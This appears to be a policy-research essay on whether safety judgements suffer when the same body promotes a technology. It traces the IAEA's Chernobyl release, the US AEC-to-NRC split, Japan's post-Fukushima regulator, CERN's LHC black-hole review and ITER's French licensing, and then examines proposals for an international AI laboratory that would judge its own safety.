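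The news release is harder to defend. It opened by saying that "a total of up to 4000 people could eventually die" from the accident's radiation, and explained only further down that this figure covered the 600,000 most exposed people. It mentioned that five million people lived in contaminated areas, but its estimate left most of them out, even though its title included the phrase "the true scale of the accident". Greenpeace's *IAEA deliberately downplays Chernobyl death toll to pave way for nuclear renaissance* (2005) made this objection within two days. openDemocracy later said the opening claim "wasn't true". Fairlie and Sumner called the choice of figure manipulative at the least.

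The gap between the release and the technical report suggests a conflict of interest, but several parties had a motive. The release recommended relaxing the official contamination zones and cutting benefits for people in less affected areas, which would have saved the three governments money. Michael Repacholi, the head of WHO's own radiation programme, called the Forum's findings "a reassuring message". The copy of the release catalogued as IAEA's *Chernobyl* (2005) lists an IAEA press officer as a contact, but this does not show who chose the number.

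WHO published the larger total the following year. The IAEA still gave the Forum's figure as "a total 4000 deaths" in a later article, where it defended the Forum against a Greenpeace estimate of about 100,000 deaths.

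## What happened when countries separated promotion from regulation?

The United States and Japan each had one organisation that both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The United States split the tasks in 1974, when Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Japan did the same in 2012, after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Unlike the IAEA, national regulators can refuse a licence or shut a plant, so these two countries offer a more direct test of whether promotion weakens safety decisions and whether separation strengthens them.

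### Why effort moves to the goal that is easier to see

Officials can neglect safety without meaning to. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort between several tasks while the employer sees only imperfect measures of the results. With two tasks, the worker earns:

pay = fixed wage + b₁ × (measured result of task 1) + b₂ × (measured result of task 2)

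The worker puts effort into each task until the time and fatigue of doing a little more would outweigh the extra bonus. If both tasks use the same working hours, a higher b₁ leads the worker to spend less time on task 2. If the employer can't measure task 2 at all, b₂ is zero, and a large bonus for task 1 may do more harm than good. This helps explain why many employers pay a flat salary even when they could measure part of the job. It can also be a reason to give the measurable tasks to one person and the others to someone else.

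The legal scholar Biber applied similar reasoning in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) to government agencies, which rarely earn bonuses but compete for budgets and praise. According to Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), Biber expects agencies to do badly at goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones, because success at the hard-to-measure goals brings fewer rewards.

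Suppose an agency has 100 engineers and two goals, getting reactors built and avoiding accidents. Each goal has diminishing returns, so *n* engineers working on it produce √*n* units of public benefit. The best split is then 50 and 50. But Congress can count reactors, while an accident that never happened leaves nothing to count. If safety work earns the agency only a third as much credit as equally valuable work on reactors, the agency gains most by putting 90 engineers on reactors:

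| Credit the agency receives | Engineers on reactors | Engineers on safety | Total public benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for both goals | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| A third as much for safety | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| The same, after Congress doubles the credit for reactors | 97 | 3 | 11.6 |

In the last row, Congress has only pressed harder for reactors. It has not asked for less safety, yet most of the remaining safety engineers have moved.

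Congress could not learn much from the accident record about how carefully an agency regulates. If the chance of a serious accident each year is 1% under careful regulation and 2% under careless regulation, the careful agency has a 90% chance of a decade without one and the careless agency has an 82% chance, so most of the time Congress would see no difference.

### The US Atomic Energy Commission

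The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the spread of civilian nuclear power a national goal. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to develop reactors, persuade companies to build them, and license what the companies built.

The AEC's priorities showed within two years. A group of companies wanted to build a fast breeder, an advanced reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, near Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), found too little information to be sure the plant would be safe. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August 1956 the AEC approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before the reactor ran. Harold Vance, who voted for approval, admitted that the AEC would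 not ordinarily do this, but thought waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan.

The NRC's own history of the period gives an explanation very close to the multi-task model. AEC officials cared about accidents, but safety was a matter of judgement, and "the desire for tangible signs of progress was more compelling". The Detroit reactor did have an accident in 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some fuel melted, though little radiation escaped.

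Congress considered separate agencies after the Detroit affair. Its staff advised against them, mainly because it would be hard to recruit good people for purely regulatory work. The American consultants had said the same about inspectors in 1946. Congress instead passed a law in 1957 that made the ACRS permanent and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on licence applications and hold public hearings on the applications. The AEC disliked all three measures but accepted them because the same bill gave reactor owners the government insurance they wanted.

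The AEC first lost some of its authority after fallout from weapons tests alarmed the public. In 1959 President Eisenhower created the Federal Radiation Council to advise him on radiation limits, so that the AEC would no longer be the government's main voice on the subject. But the AEC's chairman had a seat on the Council, and the AEC still ran much of the research and kept the power to license reactors.

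The AEC could be strict about safety where protest had drawn public attention and neglect would hurt the agency. It adopted lower dose limits during the fallout controversy. In 1971, after two scientists at a laboratory it funded had accused it of accepting thousands of cancers, it proposed cutting the permitted releases from nuclear plants about 100-fold. Most radiation specialists thought the two scientists had greatly exaggerated the danger.

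### The cooling tests

Nuclear fuel stays hot after a reactor shuts down and can melt if it loses its cooling water. Engineers had trusted the containment building, the strong shell around a reactor, to hold even a molten core. Then utilities began ordering much larger reactors, and the ACRS warned that a molten core might break through the shell. A task force agreed in 1967 that it could. Safety now depended on emergency cooling systems, which engineers had tested very little.

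The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho to study the problem. But it repeatedly moved money from this and other safety research to the breeder reactor, despite complaints from the ACRS and its own regulatory staff. The regulatory staff was also badly overstretched, growing by about 50% between 1965 and 1970 while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests of emergency cooling systems. They heated a model core nine inches long, let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant's path, and about 90% of it poured out through the break without reaching the core. The tests showed that the AEC could not rely on its methods for predicting what would happen. They did not establish that the systems would fail in a real reactor, because a real core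 is 144 inches long and the model differed from a real reactor in many other ways.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld information even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities were demanding faster licences, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The rules still meant that some plants would have to run at lower power. At public hearings that began in 1972 and took up 135 days, the AEC's experts disagreed about whether the rules were good enough.

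This is the best evidence in the American case that promotion affected safety work, because it includes the budget and the timing as well as what critics said. It is weaker evidence that the reactors were unsafe. The AEC's regulators thought the designs were basically sound, and when a large reactor lost its coolant in 1979, the emergency system started as intended.

The AEC had also begun to change before Congress abolished it. Seaborg's successor, James Schlesinger, told industry leaders in October 1971 not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He wanted it to act as a referee. But trust did not recover, and critics kept comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse.

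### The 1974 split and what Kemeny found

Nixon wanted to separate the tasks for a different reason. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, he wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and, presumably, do it faster. Congress gave the AEC's development work to a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and its regulatory work to the NRC. The NRC opened in January 1975 with a clear legal duty to put safety first. It also took over the AEC's staff and pending applications.

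On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its two reactors. The operators misread the situation and sharply reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. About half the core melted, but the containment held. President Carter asked a commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate.

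The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. One NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The report also found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing that it neglected safety as a whole.

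The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) labelled problems that affected many plants "generic" and then licensed each plant without solving them. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for further study of possible accidents before the Three Mile Island reactor that later melted went into operation. NRC staff called this a generic issue and the reactor was licensed two years later with the issue still open. Shortly before the accident, the NRC's main inspector for the reactor completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without physically examining any equipment. Another inspector had noticed that operators at an Ohio plant cut off emergency cooling during a similar incident in 1977. He spent about five months trying to interest his superiors, then went directly to two commissioners a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

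The multi-task model offers a possible reason why the split had not fixed this. Congress had separated promotion from regulation, but the NRC still had to issue licences, which were easy to count, and look for dangers nobody had yet noticed, which was hard to measure. Licensing could take effort away from the search for dangers even at an agency with no wish to sell reactors. Some of the other faults were ordinary bad management. Offices did not share information, and the commissioners were unsure of their role.

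The NRC responded by improving operator training, stationing at least two inspectors at each site and setting up an office to study incidents across plants. The Kemeny Commission had wanted a single administrator from outside the agency to replace the five commissioners, but the NRC kept its five-member structure. By 1996 the NRC had been separate for longer than the AEC had licensed private reactors, but *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, still accused it of leaving generic safety problems unsolved for decades.

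### Japan

From 2001 Japan's nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), a branch of the economics ministry. An IAEA team praised its independence in 2007. Officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry, so an inspector's next job could be promoting nuclear power. NISA sometimes promoted nuclear power itself. In 2011 the utility Chubu Electric revealed that NISA had asked it in 2007 to fill seats at a public meeting on plutonium fuel and arrange favourable questions.

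After the accident, Japan's parliament set up an inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine. It interviewed more than a thousand people and concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made. NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi, but NISA had not made TEPCO act. The inquiry called this regulatory capture, meaning the regulator had come to serve the companies it regulated. TEPCO knew far more about its plants than NISA did and used this advantage to weaken or delay new rules.

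The inquiry also criticised the Nuclear Safety Commission, which had relied on the industry's arguments even though it was outside the economics ministry. In 1993 the commission had asked the utilities to draft the reasons why plants need not prepare for a long loss of power.

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both bodies. It is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions, and the law limits its staff's return to ministries that promote nuclear power. But most of its first employees came from NISA.

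The NRA has been much tougher. It introduced stricter standards in 2013 and made every reactor pass them before restarting. By the end of 2024, 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted. The NRA barred TEPCO from running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the world's largest, for more than two years because of security failures. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor under the new standards for the first time, because the owner of Tsuruga 2 could not rule out an active fault underneath. The accident itself must explain part of this, since any Japanese regulator would have become stricter after three meltdowns.

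The government still bypassed the NRA on how long reactors may run. In 2022 it decided to allow operation beyond 60 years, and the following February the NRA approved matching safety rules by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said that no new scientific finding justified the change, and a colleague who voted for it complained of being rushed. Parliament then gave the economics ministry the power to approve the extra years, although old reactors must still pass the NRA's safety checks.

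### The case against a pure regulator

In the example, an agency that assigned all 100 engineers to safety would produce a public benefit of only 10, less than in any row of the table. Critics of the NRC think that separation created this problem. Politicians and the press blame a regulator for accidents but not for the pollution from a coal plant that stays open because a reactor is late.

Suppose a reactor would replace a coal plant whose pollution kills 20 people a year. Two more years of safety review would mean 40 more deaths from pollution. To be worth the delay, the review would have to prevent at least 40 expected deaths, for instance by making an accident that would kill 4,000 people one percentage point less likely. Most reviews probably achieve much less. But the result depends heavily on what the reactor would replace. A two-year delay to a reactor that would replace wind turbines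 would cause few deaths, if any.

The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours nuclear power, argues in *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* that the NRC should count such costs. Congress went only part of the way in the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The Act required the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

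Opponents thought even this went too far. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had fought the AEC over emergency cooling, said Congress was about to "erase 50 years of independent nuclear safety oversight". The NRC's lawyers disagreed. In *Mission Statement Update Options*, Ezell, Gamin and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Congress had removed language from an early draft that would have made improving "the general welfare" part of the NRC's mission. The final Act also required the new statement to respect the 1974 law. They concluded that the NRC remained a "non-promotional" regulator. According to the investment firm Nucleation Capital, the new mission statement commits the NRC to protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

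In May 2025 President Trump went much further with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He accused the NRC of a "fundamental error" in guarding against remote risks "instead of efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy". He ordered staff cuts, an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, and a complete revision of the NRC's rules by November 2026. He also told the NRC to weigh nuclear power's economic and security benefits when licensing. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners.

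The order's main evidence of failure is that 133 of the reactors the United States approved between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two of those approved since then have entered service. But the NRC had already existed for three years by 1978. Utilities then stopped ordering reactors, as the NRC's own history records, so the agency had hardly any new plants to approve for decades. Costly rule changes after Three Mile Island discouraged orders, but so did high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand.

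The NRC then quickly began rewriting its rules. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly its most consequential in a generation. It also proposed dropping the principle that plants and hospitals must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reported that the limits would not change and that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it was "just removing the ambiguity". The proposal to drop the principle was still pending in late August, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

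The NRC also finalized changes to its contested hearings in October. According to its announcement in Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), the agency expects to complete most cases in about a year, when they often used to take several. Hearings will start before its staff have finished their technical review, so opponents of a reactor may have to argue their case before they have seen the full safety analysis.

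Another rule lets companies support their applications with results from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has already tested. The department inherited the AEC's promotional work, so the rule gives evidence from the promoting side of the 1974 split a formal role in the regulator's decisions. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their reactor differs from the one tested. Trump's order had gone further and directed the NRC not to revisit risks that the earlier tests had addressed.

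None of this yet shows whether American reactors will become less safe. The NRC can report shorter hearings within a year or two, but any effect on the accident rate could take decades to appear.

### What separation changed

Separation changed who made the final decisions on safety. At the AEC, the commissioners who approved the Detroit reactor were also responsible for the programme it was meant to advance. The NRC had no such responsibility. In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, it withdrew its full endorsement of a summary that rated the risks of nuclear power as very small compared with those of fires or dam failures. The AEC had commissioned the study being summarised, and critics had complained that the study's data did not support the summary. The AEC would have found withdrawing the endorsement much harder, since it was telling the public that nuclear power was safe.

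People could also appeal to the 1974 law when politicians wanted the regulator to promote nuclear power again. The NRC's lawyers used it in 2024 to argue for a narrow reading of the ADVANCE Act. The 1974 law gave less protection against a president who could dismiss commissioners and order new rules.

In both countries the new regulator began with many of the old one's staff and still depended on companies for much of its information. Someone still had to weigh the need for electricity against the risks of nuclear power. Separation moved more of that choice to presidents and parliaments, who answer to voters but may know little about reactors. Separation can also make coordination harder. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) finds, using a formal model, that although competing missions hurt an agency's performance, splitting them can be worse when the underlying work needs close coordination.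 Reactor safety may be such a case, since regulators need to understand new designs early.

Some of the most useful warnings in the American record came from the ACRS, whose work did not depend on the split. It questioned the Detroit reactor and warned about containment while the AEC was still both promoter and regulator, and it asked for more study of the Three Mile Island reactor under the NRC. Each time it could only advise, and officials who wanted to keep a project moving could ignore it. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NRC narrowed the committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, such as those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman supported the change. But the Three Mile Island reactor had an ordinary design and a sister unit that had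 been running for years, so a review limited in this way might not have covered it.

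## Who judges safety when an international project runs its own machines?

The US Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors that private companies would run. The Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946, would have run its own, but governments never created it. Two later projects run their own large machines, and people who want a "CERN for AI" often point to one or both. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, decided for itself whether its biggest machine might destroy the Earth. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, must satisfy the French nuclear regulator, which blocked a crucial part of the assembly in 2022.

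### CERN's case for its collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides two beams of protons in a 27-kilometre circular tunnel. Critics feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would slowly consume the planet. In 1999, physicists reviewing an American collider called a machine capable of making black holes "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, other theorists calculated that the LHC, which CERN was already building, might make one every second if space has hidden extra dimensions. The legal scholar Eric Johnson tells this history in *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

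CERN commissioned a study from six physicists, one of them on its own staff. In 2003 they concluded that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974 but nobody had observed. The following year William Unruh, a leading authority on Hawking radiation, co-wrote a paper that said it was an open question whether real black holes emit it.

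CERN then set up a second group. Its report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), lists four authors from CERN and a fifth, Igor Tkachev, from a Russian institute. According to Johnson, an earlier version gave Tkachev a CERN affiliation too. For black holes, the group relied on a longer paper by one of its members, Michelangelo Mangano, and Steven Giddings of the University of California, who had already secured a visiting post at CERN.

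The group's main argument needs no theory of black holes. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, and some collide with more energy than the LHC can produce. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of these strike each square centimetre every second. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds (4.5 billion years) old, so the total is:

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²² collisions

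About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over their lifetime. Cosmic rays striking the Earth have already produced the equivalent of more than 100,000 full LHC programmes without destroying it.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledged a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep much of the ray's speed and might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a head-on collision at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth in either case, but a neutral one might not. The group therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. If cosmic rays made black holes that could quickly destroy a planet, they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. In the worst case that Giddings and Mangano considered, the Earth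 might last only 300,000 years. They ruled that case out mainly by the survival of eight known white dwarfs.

The Council of CERN's member governments asked for an independent opinion, which came from the Scientific Policy Committee, 20 outside scientists who advise the Council. Five of them, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined and endorsed the report. The full committee agreed unanimously before the Council met in June 2008, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council looks forward to imminent start-up of the LHC* (2008). A peer-reviewed journal published the report on 5 September, five days before the first beam.

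### The judges' stake in the result

Johnson objected that the people who judged the collider wanted it to run. If a drug company relied on a safety panel of five employees, he wrote, there would be "a scandal of epic proportions". The use of outside reviewers only partly answers this objection, because they belonged to the same field. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, cites CERN's statement that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. Many of the others have friends there or hope to use its results.

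Some of the record supports him. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis's group, relying on their paper, wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the reviewers' *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* called the result a "safety proof". By September CERN's Director General, Robert Aymar, was dismissing any suggestion of risk as "pure fiction" (CERN, 2008). The wording became more reassuring as it moved up the organisation, though nobody had produced new evidence in those few months. Ellis later told *Physics World* that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion", although he thought the community had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate its case.

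Physicists with a stake in an experiment may also tolerate more risk than other people would. Three of the four members of the 1999 American panel planned to do experiments on the collider they were reviewing. Under one set of assumptions, they could only show that the chance of destroying the Earth was below one in 5,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticised their reasoning, they revised the limit to one in 50,000 and stopped trying to say what risk was acceptable.

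Johnson also treats CERN's changing arguments as a sign of bias. This is less convincing, because the theory had changed and an honest reviewer would also have had to respond. Johnson writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation after Unruh's paper, but Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to decay that way. They also added arguments that would hold even if black holes did not decay.

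CERN published its reasoning, so outsiders could test it. Seven weeks after Giddings and Mangano's paper appeared, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga posted two objections. Giddings and Mangano answered one within three weeks but had not answered the other by the time Johnson wrote. But Plaga could only argue, and the critics who went to court did not get a ruling on whether the machine was safe. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland, and an American court dismissed another for lack of jurisdiction.

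### Why a tiny risk needs an independent check

Experts can be wrong even when they have nothing to gain, and this matters more the smaller the risk they report. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the safety argument being sound. The total risk is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it is flawed. A safety report can give only P(X|A), the risk if its own argument is sound.

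Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that one in 1,000 such arguments has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. Then:

P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the same experts refined their estimate to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. To reduce the total much, somebody has to make a hidden flaw less likely or less dangerous.

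A reviewer can do this by finding flaws before anyone relies on the argument. Imagine one reviewer who shares the experts' assumptions and catches half of all serious flaws, and another who works independently and catches 99%. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the total risk becomes:

| Risk in the report | Total without a review | After a review that catches half of flaws | After a review that catches 99% |
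| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 91 million |

The independent review hardly changes the total in the first row, but in the last row it cuts the total about 90-fold.

Ord and colleagues took their rate of flaws from an analysis of biomedical journals, which suggested that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would deserve retraction if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Physics may be more reliable, but the LHC's own engineers and reviewers made mistakes. In 2007 a magnet failed violently in a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, which four engineering reviews had also missed. In 2008, soon after the LHC's launch, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet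 units and delayed the first collisions by more than a year.

In 2005, five years after the American collider started, two outsiders also found a flaw in its safety case. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw had not hidden a serious danger.

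That example also points to the weakest part of the calculation, P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a safety paper does not make black holes dangerous. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. A physicist could reply that it should be far lower, because a disaster would require Hawking radiation to fail, the black holes to lose their charge by some unknown process, and the evidence from the stars to be wrong.

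Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for layering their arguments in this way. But one small group had assembled all the arguments, so it could have overlooked the same problem in several of them. In 2000, the physicist Francesco Calogero had suggested guarding against this by having one team assess the risk objectively and another try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. CERN's Council asked its reviewers only for an opinion on the first team's work.

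### Radiation at CERN

CERN accepted more outside oversight of a familiar danger, the radiation its accelerators produce. The LHC's tunnel crosses the border between France and Switzerland, and CERN's legal privileges exist to keep any one member state from controlling it (Forkel-Wirth, 2016). According to Roy (2007), in *Licensing procedure for LHC*, CERN is also not a "basic nuclear installation" under French law. It therefore made separate radiation agreements with the two countries, which left different rules on each side of the border for what was technically a single site.

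The three parties replaced these with one agreement, signed on 15 November 2010 and in force from the following September. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, said in *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) that the agreement gave the host countries' authorities a formal framework for monitoring CERN while recognising its special status. CERN's radiation rules draw on both countries' laws, but CERN describes the agreement as a framework for "discussion". The agreement covers radiation and the safety of the installations. CERN had settled the question of black holes through its own committees.

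### ITER and the French regulator

ITER's partners (China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) chose a stricter arrangement. Article 14 of their 2006 agreement requires the organisation to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and several related subjects, so ITER is a nuclear operator under French law. In most other matters it makes its own rules, as international organisations usually do. ITER's *Rules and regulations* attributes the exception to the nuclear nature of its work. The reactor will use radioactive tritium as fuel, and the reaction will make parts of the machine radioactive too.

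France authorised the installation in 2012, and ASN set "hold points", stages of the work that ITER could not pass without ASN's approval. One came before ITER welded the sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber where fusion will take place, because those welds would be very hard to undo. In January 2022 ASN refused to lift this hold. It wanted better evidence that the shielding would protect people from radiation and that the building's foundations could carry the weight. It was also concerned that the first sections did not fit together accurately enough.

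That November ITER announced that the edges of the sections needed repair. It had also found corrosion cracks in cooling pipes on the thermal shields around the vessel. ASN's objections had not been about the pipes, but they would have been much harder to reach after welding. In 2023 ITER lifted out a section it had already lowered into place, and in April 2025 it began installing repaired sections.

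ITER had planned to switch the machine on in 2025. Under the schedule it presented in 2024, research starts in 2034, and operation with tritium moves from 2035 to 2039. ITER put the extra cost at about €5 billion. Only part of the delay can be due to the regulator, since the repairs would have taken years anyway, and the pandemic and late deliveries had already made the 2025 date unrealistic.

France had an interest in ITER, having campaigned to host it, and benefits from the jobs and contracts. But ASN did not answer to the project's managers, and people in France would suffer most from an accident. Although no regulator had licensed a fusion machine of this size, ASN had the expertise to judge the work because it oversaw more than 50 power reactors and knew about shielding, foundations and welds. No host-state regulator had comparable experience to draw on in assessing microscopic black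 holes.

The partners had accepted French law before any dispute arose. If France had asked for this power in 2022, with billions already spent and the sections waiting to be welded, they would have had strong reasons to refuse. The hold point also put the burden of proof on ITER, which had to convince ASN before it could weld. At CERN, the burden fell on the critics, who never found a court that would stop the machine.

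## Would a joint AI laboratory that judged its own safety face the same conflict?

Several proposals for a joint AI laboratory borrow CERN's name, and some also borrow its way of judging safety. Their supporters usually explain what the laboratory would build, who would pay for it and how states would share the benefits, but are often much vaguer about who could declare a system too dangerous to build or release. A laboratory that made this decision itself would face a stronger version of the IAEA's conflict, although it would have one advantage if it had no rivals.

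### Laboratories that would judge themselves

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the most ambitious plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and everyone else would have to stay below a cap on the computation used to train a model. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones, make them "provably safe", and only then slowly expand them. If it could not prove a system safe, it "would stop building and wait for new evidence".

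This is a strict rule, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would apply it. They write that research would move on to more powerful systems once the earlier ones "are deemed to be sufficiently safe". They mention a monitoring agency once, in a passage about limits on computation, and add that an auditing body like the IAEA "could be complementary to MAGIC". Unless governments created such a body, MAGIC's own staff would probably decide whether its systems were safe enough.

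*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) gives MAGIC more power. MAGIC would also enforce the worldwide cap and regulate companies' larger projects below it, or certify another regulator to do so. It could develop the tests that count as evidence of safety, and it could build powerful systems once "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" had compelling evidence that this was safe. The leaders would be a limited check, because they would depend on the researchers for that evidence. Miotti objects to AI companies' voluntary safety policies because "the company is allowed to decide what level of risk is worth incurring". MAGIC's researchers would have much the same freedom, though they would share it with world leaders.

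A far more detailed European plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), describes a laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. A board of political representatives from the member countries would appoint the director, approve the safety rules, and decide on major releases and increases in scale. This board would operate "without formal external oversight". A second board, of independent experts, would audit whether the laboratory followed its safety rules. However, the political board would appoint these experts, who would also help write the rules and share responsibility for making sure staff followed them. The plan protects the experts fairly well from the director, but not from the governments that own the laboratory.

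The newest plan of this kind is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The plan is based on Intelsat, an organisation through which governments jointly owned communications satellites. Governments would buy shares in the project, hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and vote in proportion to their shares. The draft defines a safe model partly as one that has been "extensively tested and evaluated", but does not specify who would do the testing.

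Under this treaty, deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founding countries 15% between them, for a total of 67%. The founders could therefore approve a release by themselves, and each would profit from it in proportion to its investment. Forethought also suggests that two-thirds of the founders should have to agree, so that any four of the nine could block a release, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

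Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suggests a looser version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, with companies and countries gradually merging their efforts. They would first agree on a joint policy for scaling up AI safely and attack one another's models to find flaws, with "everyone checking everyone's homework". This could work well while the partners still had separate teams and models. But they would then pool their resources to build one system or a few, which would make the checkers part-owners of what they were checking. Brundage wants a wider range of people to approve the riskiest decisions but leaves open who they would be.

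### Plans with a judge outside the laboratory

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) assigns building AI models and judging their safety to different bodies. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would build the most advanced models, while an International AI Agency would set standards and monitor whether developers met them. National regulators might also block a model's release unless independent tests showed it was acceptably safe.

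But Belfield deliberately gives the agency a "dual mandate" modelled on Article II of the IAEA Statute. It "would not seek to prevent frontier AI development but rather to promote it", as long as the work was safe. The agency would have no models of its own to defend, but it would still have a stake in AI's reputation. Judging by the IAEA's record, that stake would matter more when the agency told the public how much harm an accident had done than when it checked measurable quantities, such as the number of chips in a data centre.

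The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* divides the tasks more clearly. It lists an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a laboratory for joint research, and a separate mechanism for settling disputes. *A Narrow Path* puts the tasks in sequence. Countries would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then set up a stable system of international oversight, and only afterwards work on the science of powerful AI under human control.

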